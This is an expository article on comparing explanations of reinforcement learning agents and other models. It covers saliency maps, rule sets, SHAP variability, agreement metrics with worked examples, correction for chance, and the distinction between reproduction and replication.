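# Comparing explanations across AI agents: agreement metrics, replication and reproducibility

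## What does it mean to compare explanations across agents?

Explainable reinforcement learning is a field of AI research that tries to explain the actions of agents, which are systems that observe a situation and choose what to do. An explanation method takes a trained agent and returns an account of what its decisions depend on, such as a heatmap, a list of rules or a paragraph of text. These accounts are hard to check because, as Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, there is usually no known correct account of what goes on inside a neural network. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. One is comparison, in which they apply a method to several agents and check whether the explanations agree where the agents are alike and differ where they are not.

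### Two Breakout agents with the same score

In the Atari game Breakout, a paddle at the bottom of the screen knocks a ball into a wall of bricks at the top, and the aim is to destroy them all. An agent playing the game receives the screen as a grid of pixels and chooses how to move the paddle. The rule it uses to choose is called its policy. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) defines a policy more precisely, as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in every situation. The policy is usually a neural network, and no programmer writes it by hand. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent plays, receives a reward when things go well, and adjusts its network to collect more reward.

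Chance affects training at several points. The network starts with random weights, and the agent tries random moves to find out where they lead. A random seed is the number that fixes these random choices. The same training procedure with a new seed produces a different agent, perhaps a very different one, because the agent's moves determine which situations it learns from.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained Breakout agents with several learning algorithms, including PPO and QR-DQN. PPO adjusts the policy directly, while QR-DQN learns to predict the range of future rewards each move may bring, and the agent plays the move with the best prediction. Both kinds of agent ended at about 400 points, so they can't be told apart by score.

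Saliency maps can differ between agents trained with different algorithms. A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel by its influence on the network's output. Beylier and colleagues added up these scores for each object on the screen and averaged the results over a fixed set of 50 screens. The bricks received about 60% of the total in QR-DQN agents and about 20% in PPO agents.

The two heatmaps suggest that the two kinds of agent learned to play Breakout in different ways, but they are not enough on their own to establish it. Such a difference would not be surprising. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that policies with equal total reward can follow strategies with very different content.

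### Forms of explanation

Heatmaps are one kind of explanation among several. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts the methods by what they explain: a single action, a sequence of actions, or the whole policy.

Saliency maps explain single actions, though a video of them can still reveal something unexpected about an agent's strategy. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined a strong Breakout agent that tunnels, meaning it keeps hitting one part of the wall until the ball gets through and bounces around behind the bricks. The agent went in and out of a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, whereas the natural guess was that promising spots for a tunnel would become salient early in the game and stay that way.

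A rule set states all or part of a policy in a form that people can read. Veronese and colleagues record an agent's choices and use a program to learn logical rules that fit them. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) mined rules from agents in a Pac-Man game, where PPO agents played recklessly and ran into dangerous ghosts. The PPO agents' rules seldom included a condition on whether a ghost was scared, and therefore safe to chase. They differed sharply in this respect from the rules for agents trained with DQN, an older relative of QR-DQN.

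Summaries of behaviour show selected scenes of an agent acting, but not the reasons for its actions. *I Don't Think So* (2021) selects situations in which two agents' policies disagree, so the explanation itself compares the agents.

Training-data attribution instead explains a decision by the past experience the agent learned from. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) re-examine one such method, by Deshmukh and colleagues, in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*. The method sorts recorded stretches of play into clusters, retrains the agent with each cluster left out in turn, and attributes a decision to a cluster whose removal changes that decision.

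A language model can produce written reasoning, or a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. People often read that text as an explanation of the model's behaviour, but the behaviour may not depend on it.

### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

When someone reports that explanations disagree, it matters a great deal what they changed.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a good method should show |
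|---|---|---|
| One method on two agents | Method, code, settings, inputs | Similar explanations for similar agents, different ones for different agents |
| Two methods on one agent | Agent, inputs | Agreement, provided both methods address the same question |
| One method run twice on one agent | Everything except the method's own random draws | The same explanation, up to a small sampling error |
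| One method as coded by two teams | Agent, inputs, settings | The same explanation |

For one method on two agents, Schuster and Boge state the requirement in two halves. Let D(f, f′) be the distance between two models and d(X(f), X(f′)) the distance between their explanations. Then:

- if D(f, f′) < ε, then d(X(f), X(f′)) < δ
- if D(f, f′) > ε′, then d(X(f), X(f′)) > δ′

The thresholds are tolerances that the researcher has to choose for each case. The second half is easy to forget, but it rules out methods that give every agent the same explanation. A method that traced the outlines of the bricks for every agent would pass the first half perfectly. Since the same explanation may occasionally be correct for different models, Schuster and Boge also offer a weaker version in which such matches only have to be rare.

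The hard part is D, deciding what makes two agents similar. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) lists a strict criterion called "implementation invariance", under which two models with the same outputs for all inputs should get the same explanation, whatever their internals. Equal Breakout scores fall far short of this criterion, because two agents could choose different moves on a large share of screens and still both finish near 400.

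Matching predictions on a whole dataset may not be enough either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used 24 datasets to compare classifiers that made identical predictions. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two rankings of features by importance correlated at less than 0.5, mostly when the classifiers were different types of model, such as a tree-based model and a linear one. The explanation method may not be at fault, because models that gave the same yes-or-no answers on these cases could still differ in how confident they were or in how they would treat other inputs.

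The literature on the "disagreement problem" compares two explanation methods applied to the same agent. It is reasonable to expect the methods to agree only if they have the same goal. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things to explain about an agent: its behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and its predictions of those outcomes. In Breakout, the pixels that make the agent move left need not be the pixels that make it predict a high score, so two correct heatmaps could look quite different. Even methods with the same goal can disagree. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) observes that LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, rest on different assumptions and should be expected to differ even when both are faithful (both reflect what drives the decision). *EXCODER* (2026), which studies models that classify time series, sensibly scores agreement across training runs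 separately from agreement across methods.

Two runs of the same explanation method on the same model and input can disagree when the method involves randomness, as SHAP usually does. SHAP credits each feature with the average change in output when that feature joins a set of other features. The number of such sets doubles with every added feature, so the software usually samples them, and it fills in the "absent" features with values from a random background sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one run on a refused loan application ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, on the same model and applicant, ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. How often runs disagree depends on the setting. With one type of neural network, the top feature stayed the same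 in about 96–97% of runs on two small datasets. On a large credit dataset, two runs differed in their top feature 42.9% of the time.

Unfortunately, it is easy to make explanations more stable without making them more accurate. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random background sample with a few cluster averages, which made reruns much more alike. But for a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features then differed from a full-background reference by more than a preset threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% with random sampling.

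The last comparison is between two teams' implementations of the same method. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's gradients along a straight path from a blank input to the real one, on a network that detects a heart conduction disorder from electrocardiograms. Two software libraries with identical settings produced attributions with a mean rank correlation of −0.14 over 443 recordings, and the correlation didn't reach 0.5 for any recording. The other four methods in the test gave identical results in both libraries. Only one version of Integrated Gradients highlighted the M-shaped wave that doctors associate with the disorder. That version isn't necessarily the correct one, because the network may not rely on the wave at all.

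### Why a single comparison cannot identify the cause

Suppose someone trained one QR-DQN agent and one PPO agent, drew a heatmap for each, and found the gap of 60% against 20%. The same pair of heatmaps could have several causes. The agents might really depend on different things. The saliency method might respond to a property of the networks that doesn't affect play. The seeds might have been unusual. Or the code might contain an error that affects only one kind of network.

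The solution is to change one thing at a time, which takes many training runs. Beylier and colleagues did much of this. They trained ten agents per algorithm, used the same network architecture and screens throughout, and repeated the key results with three other saliency methods. They also recoloured the bricks, after which QR-DQN scores collapsed and PPO scores barely moved. A real difference between the agents is by far the most likely explanation. The cause of that difference is less clear, since each algorithm had its own settings as well as its own learning rule.

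Hwang and colleagues propose the dual-seed protocol, a check for the role of chance that takes less computation. It varies the training seed while the explainer's seed stays fixed, then varies the explainer's seed while the model stays fixed. In their tests, the training seed generally mattered more on small datasets and the explainer's seed on large ones. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) also varied the two seeds separately, using models of students in four online courses and explanations that show which changes to the input would alter the prediction. The training seed mattered much more there, so it seems one has to measure the two effects case by case.

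*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that comparing a single pair of runs can mislead. It trained models by RL under two reward objectives, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds each, and measured how far behaviour depended on the written reasoning. The accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The faithfulness objective looks better on average, but worse if only the third seed of each is compared.

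Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, conclude that researchers should study the distribution of a language model's explanations over many training runs rather than a single instance. Training randomness has several sources, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on how one dataset can yield many equally good models, reports that it is still unclear how much each source contributes.

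### Repeatability, reproduction and replication

Researchers are no more careful with the words for redoing a study. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and found eight different concerns under the one label. Three of them, which they adapt from the Association for Computing Machinery, matter most for explanation methods:

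- Repeatability: the original authors can obtain their results again with their own code and data.
- Reproduction: a different team obtains the results with the original authors' code and data.
- Replication: a different team writes its own code, possibly uses new data, and obtains qualitatively the same results.

Each step is harder than the one before. If a team cannot repeat its own experiment, there is little reason to expect that another team could do so with the same code, and even less reason to expect it of a team starting from the paper. Fixing the random seed helps with repeatability but does not guarantee it, because rounding in computer arithmetic can differ between machines.

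A successful reproduction is fairly weak evidence about an explanation method. It reuses the original code, including any bugs and unreported choices, and if it also reuses the random seed, it doesn't show how much the explanation would change with a different one. Replication is a stronger test because a new team makes those choices independently. However, a failed replication could be due to the agents, the method, chance or an error in either team's code.

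Other papers define these terms differently. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) distinguishes direct replication, where an independent team changes only the implementation, from conceptual replication, where the team tests the same hypothesis with a new experimental design. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) grades reproducibility by how much the original authors share, from a written description up to the complete experiment. Learning theorists use "replicability" for a formal property of an algorithm. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) describes a replicable algorithm as one that, for most random seeds, gives the same result on fresh samples from the same population.

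Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their work a reproducibility study, but it combines reproduction and replication as Raff and colleagues define them. The original authors gave them part of the code, covering a small grid game, and they wrote the code for an Atari game and a simulated running robot from scratch. The grid game work is therefore mostly reproduction, and the other two parts are replication.

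## How is agreement between two feature attributions measured?

To check whether similar agents get similar explanations, researchers use agreement metrics, which are formulas for how alike two explanations are. Many exist for feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its influence on the output. Several studies use six metrics from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). Krishna and colleagues first asked 25 data scientists when they would say that two explanations disagree. Of these, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 mentioned opposite signs and 18 mentioned a different order among the top features. All but one thought the raw numbers from different explanation methods were not comparable, so the six metrics use only ranks and signs.

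### The six metrics on one example

Four of the metrics look at each explanation's top k features, where the researcher chooses k. The ranking is by magnitude, so a feature with a strong negative influence can come near the top. Each metric is a count divided by k:

- Feature agreement counts the features that are in both top-k lists.
- Rank agreement counts those that also have the same position in both lists.
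- Sign agreement counts those that are in both lists and have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement counts those with the same position and the same sign.

The other two apply to any set of n features that the researcher cares about:

- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σδ² / (n(n² − 1)), where δ is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It runs from −1 to 1.
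- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Suppose two agents play a paddle game against an opponent. Both decide to move left in the same situation, and an explanation method gives these attributions:

| Feature | Agent A | Rank in A | Agent B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.50 | 1 | 0.35 | 2 |
| Paddle | 0.30 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 |
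| Bricks | −0.10 | 3 | 0.12 | 3 |
| Opponent | 0.06 | 4 | 0.01 | 6 |
| Score | 0.03 | 5 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Wall | 0.01 | 6 | 0.02 | 5 |

With k = 3, both lists contain the ball, paddle and bricks, so feature agreement is 1. Only the bricks have the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. The ball and paddle have matching signs but the bricks don't, so sign agreement is 2/3. Signed rank agreement is 0 because the bricks, the only feature with a matching rank, have opposite signs.

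The squared rank differences are 1, 1, 0, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. Six features form 15 pairs, and the agents order three of them differently: ball and paddle, opponent and score, and opponent and wall. Pairwise rank agreement is 12/15 = 0.80.

These two agents agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the metric. The right metric depends on the purpose. Feature agreement is enough to find out which objects matter to the agents, while sign agreement is better for finding out whether the bricks count for or against a move. Signed rank agreement is probably too strict for most purposes, since swapping two almost equally important features removes two matches. A weakness of rank correlation and pairwise agreement is that they count trivial features as much as important ones. Two of the three reversed pairs above involve only features with attributions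 of 0.06 or less.

Measured agreement also depends on whether features are ranked by magnitude or by signed score. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* defines the top k as the features with the highest scores, rather than the largest magnitudes. Under that rule, bricks fall from third place to last in agent A's ranking, which lowers feature agreement to 2/3 and rank correlation to 0.43.

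Other metrics take the sizes of the attributions into account. Pearson correlation, which uses the raw values instead of their ranks, is 0.80 here, but it can be very different from Spearman's coefficient. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) shows a pair of explanations with a Pearson correlation of −0.83 and a Spearman correlation of 1.00, because the Spearman calculation ranks features by magnitude and ignores sign. Hwang and colleagues point out that Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of attributions, can be small even when the top features have changed.

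*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) compared overlap metrics with Euclidean distance on four datasets and five explanation methods. The two kinds of metric usually gave quite different results, and which showed larger differences depended on the dataset and the method. It seems sensible to report at least one metric of each kind.

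### From two methods to two agents

Krishna and colleagues designed their metrics for two explanation methods applied to one model. Comparing two agents with one method changes a few things.

The sizes of two attributions may become comparable when both come from the same method, but only if the method explains the same kind of output for both agents. An attribution of 0.1 towards a PPO agent's action probability doesn't mean the same as 0.1 towards a QR-DQN agent's predicted reward. Even a single output can mix two quantities. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) note in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that a DQN agent's output for an action reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is in it. They separated the two in their tests, and the saliency methods performed quite differently on each.

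The agents may also choose different actions. A ball on the left counts in favour of agent A's move left and against agent B's move right. The attributions then have opposite signs, even though both agents may be tracking the ball in the same way. Researchers could explain the same action for both agents, but then at least one explanation is about a move its agent didn't make. Müller and colleagues, who worked with classifiers, kept only the inputs to which both models gave the same label, and *The Impact of Stochasticity* did the same. For agents, this could exclude a large share of situations, including the ones where the agents differ most. The measured agreement would then probably be too high, so it helps to report how many situations were left out.

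Low agreement may mean that the two agents depend on different things, in which case their explanations should differ. To interpret an agreement score, one needs to know roughly what score two runs of the method on the same agent would get, and what score two unrelated explanations would get.

The first of these reference points can differ between agents. For each input, Müller and colleagues reran the sampling-based explanation methods ten times, and found that some models needed several times as many samples as others before the explanations stabilized. The default settings for LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) in a popular software library were too low for many of the models. With too few samples, two identical agents would appear to disagree.

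### How much agreement to expect by chance

The second reference point can be calculated for feature agreement. If agent A's top k features are fixed and agent B's ranking of all d features is drawn at random, each of A's top features has a probability of k/d of landing in B's top k. On average, the lists share k × k/d = k²/d features, and dividing by k gives an expected feature agreement of k/d. In the example, this is 3/6 = 0.5.

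The usual correction subtracts the chance level π from the score s and rescales the result:

corrected score = (s − π) / (1 − π)

The corrected score is 0 at the chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Applied to the example, with the assumption that random explanations have positive and negative signs equally often, it gives:

| Metric | Score | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
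| Feature agreement | 1.00 | k/d = 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | 0.33 | 1/d = 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Sign agreement | 0.67 | k/2d = 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.00 | 1/2d = 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Rank correlation | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Even after correction, the perfect feature agreement could be due to chance. There are only 20 ways to choose three features out of six, so one random ranking in 20 would also score 1. The correction accounts for the average of random scores but not their spread, and a single situation with six features can't provide much evidence either way.

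Comparing different metrics can be misleading when their scores aren't corrected for chance. Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features on a dataset of criminal defendants and found somewhat higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other metrics. Chance alone would produce a gap in that direction, because the chance levels are 0.71 for feature agreement and 0.50 for pairwise rank agreement, but only 0.14 for rank agreement.

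The correction is older than the six metrics. Kuncheva proposed it in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* for algorithms that select k of n features. If two subsets share r features, her index is (r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n), which is the same as corrected feature agreement. When two runs share two of their top three features out of ten, the plain overlap is 0.67 and the index is 0.52. Kuncheva also generated ten random rankings and compared them at every value of k. The index stayed around zero, while an uncorrected measure, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in at least one subset, was higher for larger subsets.

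In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) listed correction for chance among five properties that a stability measure should have. None of the 15 existing measures they examined had all five. Kuncheva's index, for instance, requires every subset to have the same size, so it doesn't work if researchers keep every feature above some cutoff. Nogueira and colleagues' own measure allows the sizes to vary and comes with confidence intervals. They also worry that, with so many measures available, researchers may come to favour the one that makes their algorithm look most stable.

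Some agreement metrics give high scores even to random rankings. Hwang and colleagues use rank-biased overlap, which averages the overlap of the top one, top two, top three and so on, with more weight on the shorter lists. With their settings, two random rankings of six features would average 0.67, so the two agents in the example, who score 0.79, are only 0.12 above chance.

Fully random rankings may also be too easy to beat. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, tested whether attributions for DNA models pick out motifs, the short patterns to which certain proteins bind. If a motif could be anywhere in the DNA window, the chance level ranged from 0.012 to 0.043 across proteins, simply because some motifs are longer. But the motifs tended to be near the middle of the window, and accounting for this raised the chance level for one protein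 from 0.039 to 0.070. Games have the same problem, because a paddle that is always at the bottom of the screen makes some overlap likely whatever the agents have learned.

Han and Kim report corrected scores of about −0.04 for two proteins, and they interpret these attributions as uninformative rather than as avoiding the motif. The signed rank agreement of −0.09 in the example should be read the same way.

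Hwang and colleagues build a different baseline by scrambling copies of one shared ranking by varying amounts and measuring how far apart the copies are. This gives a range of reference values for how much two noisy versions of the same ranking would differ. The range depends on how much scrambling the researcher allows, so it helps interpret the scores but is not a significance test.

Most studies then average agreement over many situations and many pairs of agents. This average can hide differences between situations. A mean of 0.5 could come from explanations that half match in every situation, or from explanations that match perfectly in half the situations and not at all in the rest. Treating the pairs as independent also overstates the amount of evidence, because pairs share agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and one unusual agent affects nine of them.

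### Comparing saliency maps

An Atari agent's network typically receives screens of 84 × 84 pixels, or 7,056 features. Exact ranks mean little at this scale, and Krishna and colleagues don't consider a top-k list of single pixels meaningful. When they grouped pixels into larger segments, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a rank correlation of 0.001 on single pixels. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the methods differ too, but the choice of unit probably matters a lot.

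Three measures are common for maps:

- Intersection over union (IoU) marks the most salient pixels in each map, then divides the number of pixels marked in both by the number marked in at least one.
- Pixel correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two maps, with each pixel as a data point.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps and averages the results. For maps a and b, each window scores (2μ<sub>a</sub>μ<sub>b</sub> + C₁)(2σ<sub>ab</sub> + C₂) / ((μ<sub>a</sub>² + μ<sub>b</sub>² + C₁)(σ<sub>a</sub>² + σ<sub>b</sub>² + C₂)), where μ is a mean, σ² a variance and σ<sub>ab</sub> the covariance. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero.

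Blur usually raises all three scores. Suppose each map marks a patch of 2 × 2 pixels, and the two patches are side by side. They share no pixels, so the IoU is 0. If blur widens each patch to 6 × 6 pixels, they share 24 of the 48 pixels they cover, and the IoU rises to 0.5. The higher score is better if the offset between the patches was meaningless, but not if one patch marked the ball and the other marked the paddle. Blur also flattens the detail within each SSIM window, which reduces the differences between the maps. Some saliency methods produce blurred maps because they cover a patch of the screen and record how the output changes, so the size of the covered patch should be the same for both agents.

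An empty background can raise the scores even more. Suppose all the salient pixels in both maps are in the same tenth of the screen, where their values average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if the two maps' values there are uncorrelated, the correlation over the whole screen is 0.78. With SSIM, a window that is empty in both maps scores exactly 1, so if 80% of windows are empty and the rest score 0, the average is 0.8. IoU is less sensitive to this, unless the researcher marks more pixels than have any saliency. The software then fills the remaining places with zero-saliency pixels, and it may well pick the same ones in both maps. Restricting the comparison to a region chosen in advance reduces this problem for all three measures.

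Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, saw a related effect when they replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer. Some methods multiply the network's gradient by the input, so their maps are zero wherever the input is zero. These maps still resembled the originals after several layers had been randomized. The rank correlation of absolute values captured this resemblance, but the rank correlation with signs included fell to about zero almost immediately.

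In a similar test, Huber and colleagues deliberately ignored sign reversals by comparing each map with both the original and its inverse and keeping the higher similarity. This makes sense for detecting any remaining resemblance to the trained network, but it would be a mistake when comparing agents, because it would hide the difference between an agent that is drawn to the bricks and one that avoids them.

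Normalisation means putting the two maps on a common scale. Multiplying a map by a positive number doesn't affect pixel correlation, but taking absolute values or cutting off negative values does. SSIM is more sensitive to scale because its constants are set for a certain range of values. If each map is scaled to sum to 1 over 7,056 pixels but the constants are still those meant for values between 0 and 1, the constants outweigh the data and almost any two maps score close to 1. Scaling affects IoU only if the cutoff depends on it. If the cutoff is half the maximum, a single very bright pixel can exclude almost everything else.

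Scaling both maps to sum to 1 also allows measures for probability distributions. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) does this to compare classifiers' saliency maps with where people looked, using pixel correlation and a similarity score derived from the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Histogram intersection is simpler and adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) shows that this equals 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences. Histogram intersection penalises concentrated maps, as *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) illustrates with maps that predict human gaze. If one map spreads evenly over 100 pixels and the other over 25 of those pixels, they score only 0.25. Scaling also removes the overall strength of the attributions, whichever measure is used, so an agent that barely responds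 to the screen gets as bright a map as one that responds strongly.

The IoU expected by chance depends on the threshold. If each map marks a share q of the pixels at random, the expected IoU is about q/(2 − q), which is 0.03 for the top 5% and 0.14 for the top 25%. A loose threshold therefore inflates the score. A very strict one can deflate it, because the score then depends heavily on small shifts in the brightest pixels. No threshold is clearly correct, so reporting several is better, as *The Impact of Stochasticity* does with the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features.

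These formulas for chance assume that an uninformative map looks like random noise. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound models, explains that a network's architecture instead leaves its own pattern on a map, such as a grid, and that the pattern differs between architectures. The chance level therefore has to be measured, for example by comparing maps from untrained networks with the same architectures, or by pairing agent A's map for one screen with agent B's map for an unrelated screen. The second method shows how much agreement comes from the architectures and the layout of the game.

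Summing saliency by object, as Beylier and colleagues did in Breakout, avoids many of these problems and produces a short list of features to which the six metrics apply.

### Separability and consistency

All of the metrics so far compare explanations one situation at a time. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, instead ask whether a simple classifier can tell which model an explanation came from. They compute explanations from models a and b for the same inputs, then train a logistic regression classifier on the attributions to predict the source. Let M be the classifier's accuracy. The separability of the two models is

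S = 2 × |M − 0.5|

An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing and gives S = 0, while an accuracy of 1 gives S = 1. Consistency is 1 minus the average separability over all α pairs of models compared:

C = 1 − (1/α) × ΣS

For example, if the three pairs formed by three agents have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their separabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the consistency is 0.4.

Watson and colleagues considered more standard measures. The Jensen-Shannon divergence would have required extra assumptions to estimate the probability distribution of the attributions. Statistical tests returned a p-value of zero for every pair of different models, so they couldn't show which pairs differed more. Separability can also reach its upper limit. In one of their trials, all six pairs of digit classifiers had accuracies between 0.973 and 0.979.

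High separability means that two agents' explanations differ systematically, but the difference may be small. Suppose agent A always gives the wall an attribution of 0.01 and agent B always gives it 0.02. A classifier could separate them perfectly, even if they agree on everything important. Separability can also be low when agreement is poor, because the classifier isn't told which situation each explanation belongs to. If agent B gave the same explanations as agent A but for the wrong situations, S would be 0 even though the agents might disagree badly in each situation. Separability is therefore useful alongside the other metrics but is a poor replacement for them.

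The accuracy should also be measured on explanations that the classifier hasn't seen. With thousands of pixels and few examples, logistic regression can separate its own training data even when there is no real difference. Watson and colleagues use ten-fold cross-validation, which normally tests on held-out data, but they call the result "training accuracy", so it isn't entirely clear which accuracy they report. With game screens, the held-out data should come from separate games, because consecutive screens are nearly identical. Because the formula uses an absolute value, it also counts accuracies slightly below 0.5 as separability, which makes consistency slightly too low for agents that don't differ.

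### Which situations to compare

Classifiers usually come with a test set, but an agent creates its own data by acting, so Huber and colleagues had to take their test situations from recorded gameplay, 1,000 per game. They needed only ten to tune their methods, so they looked for small subsets that would rank the settings the same way as the full 1,000. An algorithm for selecting important and varied situations did well when it was set to require very different ones, but did worse than random selection when the requirement was weaker.

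With two agents, researchers can show both the same fixed set of situations, or let each agent play and explain the situations it reaches. A shared set lets researchers compare explanations pair by pair, and any difference must come from the agents or the explanation method. However, if all the shared situations come from agent A's games, agent B may never have seen anything like them. Its network could respond erratically, and the explanations would describe behaviour that never occurs when agent B plays.

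Self-generated situations avoid this but mix differences in what the agents depend on with differences in the situations they reach. Suppose two agents give the bricks 60% of their saliency when the ball is behind the wall and 20% otherwise. If the ball is behind the wall in 80% of agent A's screens and 20% of agent B's, the bricks receive 52% of the saliency on average in A and 28% in B, even though the agents would get identical explanations on any given screen. The gap reflects a real difference in how often the agents get the ball behind the wall, but not in what they depend on.

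The best solution is probably to record games from both agents and explain both agents on both sets of screens. If the gap between the agents is about the same on either set, the choice of screens is unlikely to be the cause. If the gap disappears when they see the same screens, as it would here, the agents reach different screens but respond to the same screens in the same way. If the gap appears on only one set, one agent could be seeing unfamiliar screens. Researchers can check how often that agent reaches similar screens in its own games.

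## How are rules, behaviour summaries and written reasoning compared between agents?

Researchers compare rules, video clips and paragraphs of reasoning by their wording, the actions that follow from them, or their effect on another agent. They can't use the metrics for feature attributions, which require a number for every feature, because these explanations don't provide those numbers.

### Rules

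Veronese and colleagues learn rules from an agent's recorded choices. They first translate each situation into facts, using a vocabulary they choose in advance. In a warehouse task, the vocabulary covers whether the agent is carrying a shelf, and the direction and distance of nearby agents, delivery points and shelves ready for delivery. Each recorded step becomes an example in which the agent's action should follow from the facts and the other actions should not. A program called ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. In one rule it found, the agent moves forward when it is carrying nothing and a ready shelf is at most one cell to the north.

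Each rule has a condition and an action. For a given action, let B₁ and B₂ be the sets of conditions under which two agents' rules recommend it. The syntactic distance between the agents for that action is

1 − |B₁ ∩ B₂| / |B₁ ∪ B₂|

The fraction is the same IoU used for saliency maps, but computed over conditions instead of pixels. Veronese and colleagues compare whole rule sets by averaging the distance over all actions.

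The semantic distance ignores the wording and compares what the rules recommend. If A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions that follow from the two agents' rules in one situation, the distance is

1 − |A₁ ∩ A₂| / |A₁ ∪ A₂|

averaged over many situations.

The two distances can differ a lot. Suppose two agents play a paddle game in which the software records all distances in multiples of five, and these are their rules for moving left:

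| Agent A moves left if | Agent B moves left if |
|---|---|
| the ball is on the left, at most 10 units away | the ball is on the left, at most 12 units away |
| the right wall is at most 5 units away | the right wall is at most 5 units away |

Only one of the three different conditions, the one about the wall, is in both sets, so the syntactic distance is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. But a recorded distance can't be 11 or 12, so the two conditions about the ball hold in the same situations. If the agents' other rules match, both rule sets always recommend the same actions and the semantic distance is 0.

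Syntactic distance therefore treats a slightly different threshold like a condition about a different object. Semantic distance, by contrast, can miss a difference in the reasons for a move. If the ball happens to be on the left whenever the right wall is close, a rule about the ball and a rule about the wall could recommend the same moves in every test situation.

In the warehouse task, Veronese and colleagues trained teams of two agents with 10 seeds and compared the teammates' rules at several stages of training. The semantic distance fell for every action except turning right, but the syntactic distance did not clearly fall, so the teammates' rules increasingly recommended the same actions in different words.

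Veronese and colleagues also used an adversary task, with 5 seeds. Two "good" agents try to stay near a target landmark and keep an adversary away from it, while the adversary doesn't know which of two landmarks is the target. The semantic distance between the good agents and the adversary was high, which makes sense given their opposing aims, but it was nearly as high between the two good agents. Veronese and colleagues think each good agent probably covered a different landmark. This is plausible, but unreliable rules could also produce a large distance.

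In this task, "agent 0" means the adversary in a good agent's rules but a good agent in the adversary's rules, so two identical rules could describe quite different behaviour.

The rules also leave out much of what the agents do. At the end of training in the warehouse, the rules implied the agent's actual action only about 30% of the time, up from about 8% at the start. Movements were especially hard to capture, perhaps because an agent can combine them in different ways, such as turning left three times instead of right once. The falling semantic distance is therefore better evidence of how the rules changed than of how the agents changed.

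Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, compared both the rules and the actions of eight agents trained with different seeds. The agents played CartPole, a task in which they push a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Liu divided each of the four measurements of the cart and pole into four ranges, which gives 256 possible conditions. A condition and an action became a rule if the agent took that action at least 8 times under the condition and at least 70% of the time the condition held. All agents shared the same ranges, so each condition covered the same situations for every agent.

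The average intersection over union (IoU) between two agents' rule sets was 0.56. Liu looked more closely at one pair with an IoU of 0.58. The two agents' rules shared 77 conditions and recommended the same action under every one. Yet on 10,000 new states from their own games, the agents chose the same action only 51.38% of the time. Always predicting each agent's most common action would have been right 51.32% of the time.

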